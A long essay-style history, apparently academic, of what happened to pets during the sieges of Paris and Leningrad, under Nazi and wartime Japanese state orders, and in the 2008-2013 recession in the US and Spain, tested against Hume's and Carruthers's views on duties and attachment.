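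Parisians were hungry when the cat butchers opened, but most were not starving. The government did not ration bread until January, when it allowed adults 300 grams a day. In early December Labouchère still believed few people were starving, although 477,000 depended on public assistance. Many Parisians preferred cat or rat to a meal without meat. The writer Edmond de Goncourt thought only women could survive without meat. By some estimates nearly 42,000 people died of hunger, malnutrition or cold during the siege, most of them probably poor. That is under 2% of the population Swim gives, and butchers were selling dogs well before the worst of the siege.

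Public affection didn't save the zoo animals either. The two elephants, Castor and Pollux, were favourites with Parisians, but butchers sold their meat to rich customers. In his diary (reproduced by Project Gutenberg), Labouchère wrote on 2 December that only the monkeys were still alive, because of a "vague and Darwinian notion that they are our relatives". He was at least partly joking. Swim adds that officials also kept the big carnivores, hoping to use them against the Prussians.

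### Leningrad, 1941 to 1942

German forces cut the last land route into Leningrad on 8 September 1941, and Finnish troops held the north. About two and a half million civilians were inside, 400,000 of them children, according to The American Scholar's *The Worst of Times*. The authorities cut the bread ration five times that autumn. From 20 November manual workers received 250 grams a day and most other people 125, though John Barber gives the lower figure as 150 in his foreword to Sergey Yarov's *Leningrad, 1941-42* (2017). About half of this bread was sawdust, cellulose and other fillers, and there was almost nothing else to eat. In January and February people died at thirty times the peacetime rate. Barber puts civilian deaths over the whole siege at about 900,000, more than half of them in that first winter.

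Pets were among the first things people ate when the rations failed. The historian Roger Moorhouse, reviewing Anna Reid's *Leningrad*, writes that people ate them before resorting to leather belts, linseed oil and wallpaper. Nobody counted the animals, but few can have survived the winter. A cat needs roughly 200 calories a day, about as much as 125 grams of the ration bread could have supplied, so an owner who fed a cat properly from the ration would have had no bread left. In Paris, by contrast, someone with money could have kept a small dog alive on bread for most of the siege.

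The Independent reports on a diary, collected by the historian Alexis Peri, in which a girl wrote that her father was so hungry he ate the family's dog. Centropa, an archive of Jewish family memories, has testimony from someone whose parents and sisters ate cats and boiled joiner's glue, and divided all their food equally. *The blockade diet* quotes a 1942 letter that gives a recipe for soup made from pets and ranks the meats by taste, with dog first, then guinea pig, cat and rat.

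These accounts cannot show what share of owners ate their own animals or how many refused to. Yarov warns that diarists recorded what struck them as dramatic, and that thousands of bedridden people judged the whole city by the few neighbours they saw. Owners who gave their bread to a dog were also less likely to live to describe it. Soviet censorship also distorted the published record, and The New York Review of Books (2018) notes that some survivors chose to avoid subjects such as cannibalism. One diarist cited by Yarov wrote "How rapidly we deteriorated", then later changed "we" to "our canteens". Survivors had more reason to hide what they did to people than what they did to pets, so the record probably somewhat overstates how well people were protected.

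### Hume on justice in extreme need

Hume's remarks on shipwreck and siege concern what people owe each other, and the sieges of Paris and Leningrad tested them. He imagined a society so short of necessities that neither thrift nor work could save most of its members. He asked whether people in a besieged city would die rather than break the rules of property to take food in front of them, and he thought they obviously would not. He reasoned that rules that exist only because they are useful no longer serve a purpose once a society is about to perish anyway, and that breaking them can do no greater harm.

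Hume added two examples about food. Even in a milder shortage, the authorities open private granaries without the owners' consent. And if people with no government divided the bread equally during a famine, he doubted that anyone would call it criminal, even if they used force.

Hume was mainly describing what people are allowed to do, but he also assumed they would do it, and that prediction can be compared with the fate of the pets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that he regarded justice as an artificial virtue, unlike the natural ones. Kindness does not depend on rules that people have set up, which fits his apparent view that it outlasts justice in an emergency.

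In Paris, by contrast, pets lost their protection at a level of hunger that left most claims between people intact. On 14 September 1870 a group of working men proposed that the government seize all the food in the city and share it out fairly, an idea very like Hume's granaries. The government refused, though it later capped some prices and rationed meat. Swim describes men begging and stealing, women shouting outside closed butchers' shops, and an attempted insurrection on 31 October that ended without bloodshed. But restaurants went on selling meat to people who could pay, and some bought up the ration cards of families too poor to use them. Property in food was still largely intact when butchers were selling cats. This doesn't refute Hume, because Paris never reached the extreme need he described.

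Leningrad is the harder test because theft was widespread there. Reid, who worked from uncensored diaries and police reports, told Five Books about looted shops and bread carts, muggings, and "massive theft of food and ration cards". People whose cards were stolen could easily die. Yarov believed that collective morality degraded between late October 1941 and the following spring, and Moorhouse thinks society came close to complete breakdown. Reid gives a milder judgement, quoted in The Washington Times (2011), that there was a crime wave but "Anarchy did not reign".

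People's claim not to be killed held up much better. By December 1942 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, had arrested 2,105 people for cannibalism, fewer than one in a thousand of the civilians trapped in the siege. (The Washington Times gives about 2,015, probably because someone transposed two digits.) Most of those arrested had not murdered anyone. Russian has separate words for eating a corpse and killing a person to eat, and of 300 people arrested for cannibalism in April 1942, only 44 were murderers. If that share held throughout, the total includes about 300 killers. Murder for ration cards was more common, with 1,216 cases in the first half of 1942.

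The murders are the proper comparison with killing a pet, because eating a corpse breaks a powerful taboo but doesn't take a life. The two kinds of murder together come to around 1,500, or six in every ten thousand people. The true number must be higher, since police could not investigate every death when up to 100,000 people were dying each month, and a murder in a freezing flat could easily be mistaken for starvation. But even if the police missed nine murders out of ten, fewer than one civilian in a hundred died this way, whereas most of the city's cats and dogs were probably dead by spring.

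Respect for human life does not fully explain this difference. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, the authorities usually shot people who had killed for meat and made the theft of ration cards punishable by death. No one was shot for eating a cat. The timing is less clear than the numbers. Pets were among the first things people ate, and the first arrests for cannibalism followed in November. Theft spread during the same winter, but no one knows whether a typical Leningrader would have stolen bread before or after eating his dog. Protections for property and pets therefore failed at roughly the same time, while protection of human life failed later and far less often.

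Hume doubted that people starving in a besieged city would see a "means of preservation" before them and die rather than break the ordinary rules. At least nine staff at Leningrad's seed bank, which the botanist Nikolai Vavilov had built up, starved to death surrounded by edible seeds so that the collection would survive for later generations. They were exceptional, but so many people kept to ordinary rules that Hume's example needs correcting. Seventeen Moments' *Blockade Diary* describes a woman who found in November 1941 that her bread was three and a half ounces short. She went back to the shop to complain, and the assistant silently cut the missing piece and handed it over. The exchange makes sense only if both women thought the ration was still a claim that somebody might enforce.

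Hume's theory can explain this better than his examples do. In his shipwreck there is no authority, and in his famine nothing can save most people. Leningrad had a police force and a little bread, and nearly two-thirds of its civilians did not die in the siege. Rules about who got the bread were more useful there than in peacetime, because without them the strong would have taken it all. The people whom the rules did not help behaved more as Hume predicted. Barber writes that the great majority of those arrested for cannibalism were refugee women with no right to a bread ration. The police may have watched refugees more closely, but it is hardly surprising that people the system had left to starve were the most likely to break the rule against cannibalism.

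Affection for family members also survived in Leningrad. Reid, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Leningrad* (2011), writes that if a mother gave her food to a sick child, she might become too weak to queue for rations, and then the whole family would die. Reid infers from the large number of orphans that many or most parents put their children first. A survivor told Centropa that her mother's weight fell from 85 kilograms to 36 while she nursed her husband back to health. But some parents abandoned their children, and one mother smothered her 18-month-old baby to feed the three older ones, though she was apparently trying to keep most of her children alive.

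This supports Carruthers's claim that people are much more attached to their children than to their pets. It also complicates the idea that enforceable claims are always safer than affection. Leningrad's orphans had ration cards like everyone else's, and theft was punishable by death. Reid writes that the lucky ones reached children's homes, while neighbours stole the cards of others, who died alone. A legal right to bread did little for a small child that winter without an adult who cared enough to collect the bread.

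## Germany 1942 and Japan 1944: pets taken by order of the state

In London, Paris and Leningrad, it was usually a pet's owner, or someone who had caught it loose in the street, who decided to kill it. In Germany in 1942 and in Japan from 1943 to 1945, state officials made that decision. Many owners were as fond of their pets as ever and had managed to keep them fed, but they had little power to refuse.

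### The German order and Klemperer's cat

In 1942 the German authorities forbade Jews to keep pets. A wartime Jewish Telegraphic Agency dispatch, *Nazis Resume Deportation of Jews from Berlin, Munich and Frankfurt*, mentioned dogs, cats and canaries. The Sydney Jewish Museum's *Handout Antisemitic Law cards* (2025) date the decree to May and state that owners had to surrender the pets they already had. Letters from Omi (2021), a family-history blog, dates the ban to 15 February. The authorities may have decided on the ban in February and announced it in May, since Victor Klemperer, whose diary contains the best-known account of it, heard of it only in mid-May.

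Klemperer had been a professor of Romance languages in Dresden. He had converted to Protestantism, but his parents were Jewish, and under the Nazis he lost his post, car and house, according to the magazine VQR. By 1942 he and his wife Eva, who was not Jewish, shared a "Jews' House" with several other families, and the Gestapo watched them constantly. They still had their tomcat, Muschel, who had become a symbol of their refusal to give in. "The cat's tail held high in the air is our flag," Klemperer wrote, as quoted in DW's *Hitler's dogs*.

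The ban, as Klemperer recorded it in his diary, was almost impossible to evade. It applied to Jews who had to wear the yellow star and to anyone living with them, so Eva could not keep the cat in her own name. It also forbade owners to give their animals to someone else, which many Londoners had done in 1939. The couple could not have hidden a cat for long in a crowded house under surveillance. Klemperer also knew how harshly a small offence could be punished, because he had spent eight days in a cell the year before for failing to black out a window.

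On 19 May the Klemperers had Muschel put down to spare him an "even crueler fate at the hands of the Gestapo", as the history blog Of Things Forgotten (2014) puts it. This was a mercy killing, like many of those in London, but the Klemperers were almost certainly right about what would otherwise have happened.

Other owners sought exemptions by sending the authorities photographs of themselves with their cats and dogs, or by going from office to office for days, but only a few succeeded. In Prague, the Holocaust survivor Helen Lewis saw owners weeping beside their caged animals at a collection point. Officials let a Jewish friend of hers, who was in a mixed marriage, keep her husband's poodle, presumably because they did not count him as a Jew, but she could not be seen with it in public. Eva Klemperer was not counted as a Jew either, yet she could not keep Muschel, so officials must have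 applied the rules differently in different places. A few owners ignored the order, risking arrest and deportation.

The journalist Jan Mohnhaupt, whom DW quotes, regards the ban as one more step in depriving Jews of all their rights. It was also practical. Mass deportations had begun in 1941, and if Jews had no pets, the Gestapo would not have to deal with animals left behind in empty flats. Neither motive concerned the animals, since a non-Jewish family next door could legally have kept the same cat that had to die in the Jews' House. Aaron Skabelund (2011), in *Empire of Dogs*, a history of dogs in modern Japan, argues that powerful people often use animals to enforce boundaries between themselves and other humans, and the German ban is a clear example.

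### Why Japan wanted dogs and cats

Officials in Japan wanted the animals' skins. The fullest study is Hideko Nishida's *アジア太平洋戦争下 犬、猫の毛皮供出献納運動の経緯と実態* (2016), a local history of how officials collected dog and cat fur, mainly on the northern island of Hokkaido. The army lined its winter clothing with rabbit fur, and from the late 1930s the authorities had urged farmers and schoolchildren to breed rabbits. But Hokkaido's processing company collected 140,000 skins in 1943, down from 268,000 in 1939, partly because hungry families were eating their rabbits. The government was also trying to build far more aircraft, whose crews needed fur hats and flying suits.

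A member of parliament, Reikichi Kita, had suggested another source of skins in February 1940. He wanted the army to have every dog and cat killed except army dogs, and said this would also save food. The army minister, Shunroku Hata, avoided the question, saying he would need to study whether it was right to take away dog lovers' pleasure. Owners' feelings still mattered a little then, as they did to the British officials who decided against conscripting dogs.

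In April 1943 the Sapporo branch of the Imperial Rule Assistance Association, the state-backed body that had replaced political parties, began asking people to donate their dogs. The Hokkaido government extended the campaign to the whole island in February 1944, arguing that dogs were killing the army's rabbits. It told villages to kill the dogs out of public view if they could. In May a naval officer asked for cats as well, and Nishida says that no other region collected cats.

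The campaign became national when two bureau heads, one in the Ministry of Munitions and one in the Ministry of Health and Welfare, sent a joint notice to the regional governors. Nishida dates it to 15 November 1944, but the newspaper reports she reproduces appeared on 17 December and say collection would start on the 20th, so 15 December is more likely. The notice called for more dog hides and an end to rabies. The newspapers added that the campaign would prevent dog bites during air raids and ease the food shortage. Owners could donate their dogs or sell them, at three yen for a large dog and about one yen for a small one.

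The rabies argument had some basis, because the army had called up so many vets in Kanagawa, next to Tokyo, that those who remained could not control the disease. But Japanese officials had already used rabies as an excuse in the late nineteenth century to kill the dogs of people they considered unruly, according to *Running Dogs in Capitalist Japan* (2013), Joan Gordon's review of Skabelund's book. Rabies also cannot explain the exemptions, because exempt dogs only had to be inspected, while other pets had to be killed even if they were healthy.

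The national exemptions covered army dogs, police dogs, registered hunting dogs and the Japanese breeds that the state had declared natural monuments. Hokkaido also spared sled dogs and dogs that might later serve in the army. By 1942 the Imperial Military Dog Association had registered about 41,000 purebred dogs, according to a passage from Skabelund in asiamedals.info's *History of Imperial Japan Military Dog Association*. Owners of pedigree German Shepherds, unlike owners of mongrels, could hope that officials would treat their pets as future army dogs.

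### Neighbours, quotas and skins

The authorities relied on neighbours to find the animals. Households belonged to small neighbourhood groups, of about twenty households each in Sapporo, that handled food and clothing rations and supplied people for war work. In Hokkaido these groups went door to door and counted 37,074 dogs and 152,955 cats. In December 1944 the Hokkaido government used these figures to give every town and village a quota, which came to 80% of the dogs and half of the cats, and suggested dividing it among households.

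Officially, many of the animals were gifts, and the notices that neighbours passed from house to house appealed to patriotism. One in Hachioji, west of Tokyo, urged owners to form a "special attack corps" of dogs, using the military's name for its suicide pilots. In Otaru, a port in Hokkaido, one family found their cat's name on the notice. Nishida thinks many owners complied because they feared that their neighbours would call them unpatriotic and shut them out. This was a serious threat because people received their food rations through those neighbours. Popular culture also made the sacrifice seem normal. Skabelund told BYU News that wartime books and films were full of children who gave beloved dogs to the military, and that this prepared children to part with their fathers and brothers.

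One man told Nishida that he had worked for the killing teams in Hokkaido early in 1945, when he was 15. At one stop, people queued beside a stream with their animals while a clerk recorded each one, and the owners received one yen or less. The team killed the animals with a hammer in front of the people who had brought them. He still had dreams about it and had never told his family. Another man, who was ten at the time, saw a cat burst out of a sack and escape up a poplar tree. His father explained that a farm could keep one cat to catch mice.

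Nobody seems to have recorded a national total. In the year to March 1945, the Hokkaido company collected 15,000 dog skins and 45,000 cat skins, equal to about 40% of the dogs and 29% of the cats that the neighbourhood groups had counted. Nishida gives a figure of 30,000 dogs over four years, but this includes skins collected after the war. In Kanagawa, vets poisoned 17,000 dogs in July and August 1944, before the national notice, and gave each owner about 375 grams of beef or pork in exchange. In Tottori, in western Japan, owners had given up 656 of about 1,800 dogs by the middle of June 1945.

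The skins were probably of little use to the army. Nishida had specialists identify the fur in three wartime coats and three pairs of boots. They found cat fur in a coat from 1942 and dog fur in one from 1943, so the army did use both, but both coats predate most of the collections. Nishida found no proof that skins from the campaign reached soldiers, and thinks the campaign started too late for the army to turn them into clothing. The army's clothing depot in Sapporo still had 65,276 rabbit furs when Japan surrendered, and handed most of them to the Americans.

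### Owners who begged, and owners who hid their animals

In June 1945 a Tottori newspaper reported that some owners had pleaded with the officials. One said he would not feel alive without his dog. Another said he understood the war situation, but the dog had been like family for years. Others lost their tempers. The region's health office remarked that most of these people were influential. They may have felt safer complaining than other owners did, even if they loved their dogs no more. The newspaper did not say whether the pleas and complaints worked. It gave more attention to a former city councillor who brought in a dog, her newborn puppies and the tanned skin of the puppies' grandparent, and said it was sad but necessary for victory.

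Other owners probably didn't report their animals. Before the survey, Hokkaido officials thought the island had 150,000 dogs, four times as many as the neighbourhood groups found. Nishida suggests that the estimate was wrong or that people deliberately hid their pets from the survey. Much of the gap may be due to strays, which the estimate included and a door-to-door survey would mostly have missed.

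The quota results are better evidence of evasion. Hokkaido obtained only about half the dogs and 58% of the cats it had demanded, even counting all the skins from that year. Some local officials may not have pressed very hard, and deep snow must have made collection difficult, but many owners who were supposed to give up an animal evidently did not. Nishida gives no example of anyone going to prison for this. An owner who hid a dog risked the anger of neighbours who might have given up their own. The dog was also in danger if it got out, because officials treated any loose dog as a stray.

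### A pet is only as safe as its owner

If a pet has no protection except its owner, its safety depends on the owner's standing and power. The Klemperers had lost nearly all their standing and power by 1942, and Muschel died within days of the news of the ban. Japanese owners were still citizens, but they could not campaign against the government and depended on their neighbours for food. British owners in the same years had votes and a government that wanted their goodwill, and they kept their dogs. There is no reason to think that the British loved their pets more than the Klemperers loved Muschel, but the countries did differ in other ways, including how badly their armies wanted fur.

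Owners lost their rights in a democracy too when the United States forced Japanese Americans on the West Coast into camps in 1942. 50 Objects' *Amache Dog Carving* describes the Hashimoto family in California, who had traded some of their canaries for a white puppy called Sunny. "We couldn't take Sunny, no pets are allowed," Mas Hashimoto recalled. The American authorities did not want to kill the dogs, so owners could look for somebody to take them in. But families with only a few days to pack had to depend on the kindness of neighbours who still had their homes.

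These cases show a weakness in Carruthers's theory of indirect duties. He would say that the Nazis wronged Klemperer by taking away his cat, because Klemperer was a rational agent whatever German law said about him. But officials who believed they owed Klemperer nothing had no reason to respect a duty about his cat. A duty owed to the cat itself would avoid this problem, because even an official who despised Klemperer could have believed it was wrong to kill a healthy animal.

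If a duty about a dog is owed to its owner, the owner can release others from it, and Japanese owners who took the three yen apparently did so. Most of them were under such pressure that their consent meant little, so the state still wronged them. But the Tottori councillor seems to have given up his dogs willingly. If he did, Carruthers's theory implies that nobody was wronged when the puppies died, whereas Regan's view implies that the puppies were.

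Carruthers also claimed that attachment to pets is too shallow to make people fight the state. Neither country seems to have had any violent resistance over pets, which appears to support him, but fear explains this equally well. Japanese parents also let the army take their sons without rebelling, and this hardly shows that their attachment to their sons was shallow.

### Would legal rights have helped?

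One objection to legal rights for animals is that they would have made no difference, because the same governments would have overridden them. Germany already had an animal protection law, which the Nazis had introduced in 1933, but it did not protect Muschel. It was the first such law for the whole country, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Animal Protection Law (November 24, 1933)*, and it banned overworking animals and docking dogs' tails. The German text, the *Tierschutzgesetz (24. November 1933)*, also prohibited owners from abandoning a pet to get rid of it.

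This law is a poor test of the reply because it dealt mainly with cruelty and did not give a healthy cat a right to live. The regime's treatment of Jews is better evidence. They had been full citizens, and the regime removed their rights one decree at a time. It would hardly have hesitated to remove any rights their cats had. The reply therefore seems correct for Germany.

The argument is less convincing for Japan. Two bureau heads started the national campaign with a letter, and Nishida believes they did not consult the cabinet or parliament. If dogs had had a legal right to life, officials would probably have needed a new law, and a minister would have had to defend it openly, which Hata had been unwilling to do in 1940. Parliament would probably have passed the law, because by 1945 it was too weak to refuse the government much. But even a few months' delay would have saved many animals,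 since the Tottori collection began only three months before Japan surrendered.

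## The United States and Spain, 2008 to 2013: pets in a recession

The recession that began in the United States in December 2007 put pet owners under milder pressure than a war or a siege. Millions of people lost jobs or homes and had less to spend on dog food and vets, but nobody ordered them to give up their animals. Researchers found much smaller effects than the mass abandonment that newspapers and charities had reported in the United States early in the recession. In Spain, where the slump was deeper, shelters took in fewer animals as it went on.

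### The reports of "foreclosure pets"

Most of the reports blamed foreclosure, in which a lender takes a home when the owner stops paying the mortgage. According to *Give Me Shelter* (Nowicki, 2011), a law-journal article that collects many of the reports, banks foreclosed on five to six million American homes between 2007 and 2009. Families often had to move in with relatives or rent somewhere that did not accept pets. In *Foreclosures slam doors on pets, too* (USA Today, March 2008), Sharon Peters described pets "arriving by the thousands every month" at shelters, though she added that nobody knew the precise numbers. *How hard times affect animal rescue* (Animal People, 2008) counted at least one feature a week on "foreclosure pets" in major daily newspapers from late 2007.

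The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) estimated that owners could give up between 500,000 and a million cats and dogs for economic reasons. According to dvm360's *1 million pets risk during economic crisis*, ASPCA officials cited an estimate that one home in 171 was in danger of foreclosure. The United States had about 130 million homes, so about 760,000 were in danger. If 60% of those had one or two pets each, the total would roughly match the ASPCA's range. The ASPCA therefore seems to have counted every pet in a threatened home, even though many owners would have kept theirs. In September 2009, UPI's *ASPCA Says Abandoned Animals are Starving in Foreclosed Homes* repeated the estimate as the number of pets at risk from owners "abandoning them in foreclosures".

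City shelters in Los Angeles reported 16% more drop-offs and abandoned animals in the first four months of 2008 than a year earlier (Los Angeles Times, *With foreclosures up, so are unwanted pets*, 2008). In Kent County, Michigan, the humane society took in 2,998 relinquished pets in the year to February 2006 and 4,872 in the year to February 2008, a rise of 63% (dvm360, *Animal relinquishments climb with housing forclosures*, 2008). In a survey by the adoption website Petfinder, 74% of animal groups said that people were giving up or abandoning more pets than a year before (Faunalytics, *Home Foreclosure Forcing Companion Animals Into Shelters*). In Britain, the RSPCA reported a 65% rise in abandoned animals over five years (MRCVSonline, *Animal charities at breaking point*).

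These reports are weak evidence of a national wave, because journalists had good reason to visit the shelters that were overflowing. Some of the increases had also begun before the recession. The Michigan Humane Society in Detroit said that complaints about abandoned animals in 2007 were up 24% on 2006, 70% on 2005 and 151% on 2004. Those figures imply increases of 48% in 2005, 37% in 2006 and 24% in 2007, so growth was slowing as the housing crisis got worse.

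Michigan also requires every shelter to report its figures to the state. Rowan and Kartal (2018) used these reports in *Dog Population & Dog Sheltering Trends in the United States of America* and found that dog intake fell relative to the human population. Shelters killed 5.69 dogs per 1,000 people in 2005 and 2.3 in 2013. Kent County's shelter may have been filling up while intake fell at others. Intake also declined in California between 1997 and 2013, even in Fresno, where Nowicki says owners gave up 50% more dogs in 2009 than in 2008. But Rowan and Kartal were mainly interested in long trends, so their figures are better evidence against a lasting rise in intake than against one of a year or two.

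### Chicago: what would have happened anyway

Weng and Hart (2012), in *Impact of the Economic Recession on Companion Animal Relinquishment, Adoption, and Euthanasia*, tried to estimate what would have happened without a recession at the Anti-Cruelty Society, one of the largest shelters in the Chicago area. Comparing one year with the next cannot show this, so they projected the shelter's records from 2000 to 2007 forward to 2010. They used only 1 January to 15 September of every year because their 2010 data stopped in mid-September.

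Weng and Hart made the projections with Holt's exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level of a series and its yearly trend, and updates both with each new year, giving recent years more weight. The forecast is the last level plus the trend multiplied by the number of years ahead. If the level in 2007 was 500 dogs and the trend was a fall of 20 a year, the forecast for 2010 would be 440. An actual count of 470 would be above the forecast, even though it was lower than in 2007. Weng and Hart also calculated 95% limits, the range in which the count should fall 19 times out of 20 if the old pattern continued, and treated only counts outside those limits as significant.

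The researchers expected owners to give up more dogs and more cats, but the increase was clear only among dogs aged eight or over, whose numbers exceeded the projection's upper limit in both 2009 and 2010. Owners also gave up more puppies and younger adult dogs than projected, though within the limits. Cat numbers stayed close to the projection until 2010, when owners gave up significantly fewer kittens and adult cats than projected.

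Weng and Hart conclude that the recession did not greatly affect owners' decisions about pets they already had, except for old dogs. This is fair for cats but a little too strong for dogs. Counts for dogs of all three ages were above the projection, and a forecast from only eight yearly counts can easily miss a moderate change. The projections for puppies and adult dogs were also falling, so the recession may have slowed an improvement. Chance probably doesn't explain everything they found. With six groups of animals over three years, about one of the 18 comparisons should fall outside the forecast limits by chance, and four did. But two of those four were for cats, and were in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

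Weng and Hart also searched staff notes on why owners gave up their animals. A significantly larger share of owners gave cost as their main reason, especially for dogs, but the share who mentioned illness did not change significantly, and neither did the share who mentioned moving or foreclosure. That last share should have risen if foreclosures had been filling this shelter. But the notes may not be very reliable. The share of old animals given up because of illness ranged from 61% in 2003 to 4% in 2010, which suggests that staff did not record reasons in the same way every year.

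The recession had a more consistent effect on adoptions. Before 2008 the shelter had been finding homes for a growing share of the dogs that owners handed in. After that, the share fell below the projected trend for dogs of every age. People also adopted fewer kittens and old dogs than projected, and the shelter killed a larger share of its dogs than projected. The shelter had never found homes for more than a few of its old animals, so most of the old dogs that owners left there probably died.

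The data came from only one shelter, and owners could have gone to others nearby. The method also assumes that nothing except the recession changed after 2007. It is still much better evidence than the Sacramento shelter's comparison of two Decembers, with 78 pets in 2006 and 176 in 2007.

### Turlock: foreclosures and pets on the same map

Turlock is a city in California's Central Valley, which had some of the highest foreclosure rates in the country in 2008. The city's animal services said foreclosures were probably behind a rise in dog euthanasia, according to the Turlock Journal's *More dogs, cats left at shelter due to foreclosures*. Morris and Steffler (2011), in *Was pet relinquishment related to foreclosure?*, tested the connection without relying on what owners told the shelter. They took the addresses of 235 foreclosed homes from the county recorder, and only one matched an address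 for the 248 animals that owners had given up to the Turlock shelter in the same year.

Turlock had roughly 24,000 homes. If foreclosures and relinquishments had each been spread randomly among them, there would have been two or three matches. The comparison could have missed some real connections. An owner who had already moved might have given the new address, and staff would probably have recorded a dog left behind in an empty house as a stray. But the comparison would have to have missed a great many such cases for foreclosure to have been a major source of the shelter's animals.

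The two lists did cluster in similar parts of the city. Todd (2020), in *How will the economic fallout of COVID-19 affect pets?*, takes this to mean that economic hardship in general, rather than foreclosure in particular, leads people to give up pets. She may be right, but a correlation between areas cannot show what happened in individual households. If 30 families in a poor district lose their homes and 30 other families hand in unwanted puppies, the district will have high figures for both, even though no family lost a home and gave up a pet.

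The correlation also cannot show that the recession changed anything. Poor districts may have had more relinquished pets for decades. Morris and Steffler found that unneutered dogs were more likely to come from poorer areas, and their litters could add to relinquishment with or without a recession. A better test would be to check whether relinquishment rose most in the districts where foreclosures rose most, but this would need several years of data.

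### Spain: more dogs, fewer in shelters

Spain is a harder test of owners' attachment, because unemployment there rose from about 11% in 2008 to 26% in 2013. In *Epidemiology of Dog and Cat Abandonment in Spain (2008–2013)*, Fatjó, Bowen and colleagues (2015) estimated the number of pets from yearly telephone surveys of 1,045 people. They also sent questionnaires to private shelters and local councils across the country. The rates in this table are admissions, including strays, divided by the estimated number of pets.

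| Year | Dogs admitted | Dogs in Spain | Dog rate | Cat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 118,227 | 4,764,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 2009 | 115,879 | 4,674,000 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 2010 | 109,074 | 4,993,000 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 2012 | 110,809 | 5,268,000 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 2013 | 108,303 | 5,524,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Dog admissions fell by 8% while the number of dogs grew by 16%, so the admission rate fell by about a fifth. The growth in the dog population is uncertain because it is estimated from about a thousand interviews a year, but even with no growth the rate would have fallen to 2.3%. The number of private shelters in the survey rose from 289 to 356, which should have increased the count, if anything. A bigger weakness is that shelter directors supplied the figures.

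The crisis may still have done some harm, because admissions might have fallen faster without it. They kept falling afterwards, from 141,835 cats and dogs in 2013 to 137,831 in 2015, according to Fundación Affinity (2016), the pet-food company's foundation, which runs the survey. The decline was gradual and continued through both the worst years and the start of the recovery.

Shelter admissions in Spain did not rise nearly as much as one would expect from Carruthers's view that attachment to pets is shallow. If one Spanish dog in ten, about half a million, lived with somebody who had lost a job, and only a tenth of those dogs had gone to a shelter in a single year, admissions would have risen by about 50,000, or more than 40%. Most owners who lost their income must have kept their dogs, found them another home or disposed of them in some way that did not involve a shelter.

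### Why more owners mentioned money

The reasons people in Spain gave for giving up an animal showed a different trend from the admissions. In 2010 the most common were unexpected litters, a change of address and economic problems. By 2013 economic problems were the most common reason, followed by unexpected litters and the end of the hunting season, when some hunters get rid of dogs they no longer need.

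This does not prove that more people were giving up pets because of money, since a reason can account for a larger share of cases when the total falls. If 50 out of 1,000 owners mention cost in one year and 54 out of 900 do so in the next, the share rises from 5% to 6%, but only four more people mention it.

In Spain, the number of pets given up for financial reasons may have fallen between 2010 and 2013. Fatjó and colleagues report that owners handed in about 39% of the animals admitted in 2010 and 32.5% in 2013, while the rest were strays. That works out at roughly 57,000 cats and dogs handed in by owners in 2010 and 46,000 in 2013. Financial reasons, including job losses and moves, accounted for 26.9% of cases in 2010 and 30.3% in 2013. If those shares apply to the animals that owners handed in, the number given up for financial reasons fell from about 15,300 to 14,000.

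Owners abandoning pets in the street instead of handing them in could explain less than half of the fall in animals handed in, even if every additional unclaimed stray was an abandoned pet. The number of strays rose from about 88,000 to 96,000, but owners also reclaimed about 2,600 more animals in 2013 than in 2010, so the number of unclaimed strays rose by only about 5,000.

In *Reasons for Giving Up a Dog at the Animal Rescue League*, Weimer, Johnson and colleagues (2010) examined the records of 1,947 dogs that owners gave up in Iowa in 2008. "Cannot afford" accounted for an average of 6% of cases in the first half of the year and 10.7% in the second. They concluded that the recession seemed to have increased the number of dogs coming in, but these percentages do not measure how many dogs arrived. The monthly figures also varied widely, from 2% in June to 15% in August, and there was no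 earlier year for comparison. Over the whole year, more owners said that they had too many animals or were moving than said that they could not afford the dog.

The reasons owners give for surrendering a pet can understate or overstate the role of money. *Animal sheltering*, a review of research on shelters, points out that shelter databases often have room for only one reason, although a person may be moving because he has lost his job. Some owners who were too embarrassed to mention a foreclosure said they were moving. Others may have used money as an easier excuse during a recession, when nobody would think badly of them for it. Moving dropped out of the top three reasons in Spain between 2010 and 2013, so some people may have begun to describe the same situation differently.

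### Were there fewer abandoned pets before the crisis?

Fatjó and colleagues also cite unpublished surveys from before the crisis with lower counts: 94,063 dogs and 16,390 cats in 1998, and 98,803 dogs and 14,097 cats in 2004. If the surveys are comparable, the number of cats more than doubled by 2013, and the improvement after 2008 reversed only part of a large earlier deterioration.

The Spanish figures for 2007 and 2008 are probably not comparable, at least for cats. Fundación Affinity (2019) reports 24,457 cats in 2007 and 38,631 in 2008, an increase of 58%. Spain's recession had barely started in 2008, and the number of cats then fell slowly while unemployment rose sharply, the opposite of what one would expect if the crisis had caused the increase. Fatjó and colleagues first used their new census of shelters in 2008, so a more thorough count is the most likely explanation. The 20% rise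 in dogs over four years is less suspicious and may be partly real, but some of it came before the crisis.

The foundation's totals depend heavily on how it counts. It first reported just over 138,000 abandoned or lost animals for 2017, the figure in Colvet's *Más de 300 animales son abandonados cada día en España*. It then announced a new way of counting in its *Estudio Él nunca lo haría 2020* (2020), and Fundación Affinity (2022) now gives 297,760 for the same year. Comparing surveys that used different methods is therefore of very little use. The figures from 2008 to 2013 are more useful because the method stayed much the same.

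### Old dogs and new owners

In Chicago, fewer people took on new animals and owners gave up more old dogs. A healthy young dog costs about as much to keep in a recession as before, but an old one may suddenly need an operation that its owner can no longer afford. Vets and shelters elsewhere in the United States also reported more "economic euthanasia", in which an owner has an animal killed because treatment is too expensive. The head of the National Animal Control Association, who ran a shelter in Ohio, told reporters that owners' requests for euthanasia had risen by 20% in 2009.

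Neither pattern appears in the Spanish figures. Old dogs fell from 19.8% of dogs admitted in 2008 to 15.1% in 2013, or from about 23,000 animals to 16,000. The share of dogs that shelters rehomed rose from 29% to 47%, or from about 35,000 dogs to 51,000. Some of this increase may be due to record-keeping, because the share of dogs that directors listed as still in the shelter halved over the same period. Some regions, including Catalonia, had also banned shelters from killing animals to make room, which gave shelters there a strong reason to look for new owners.

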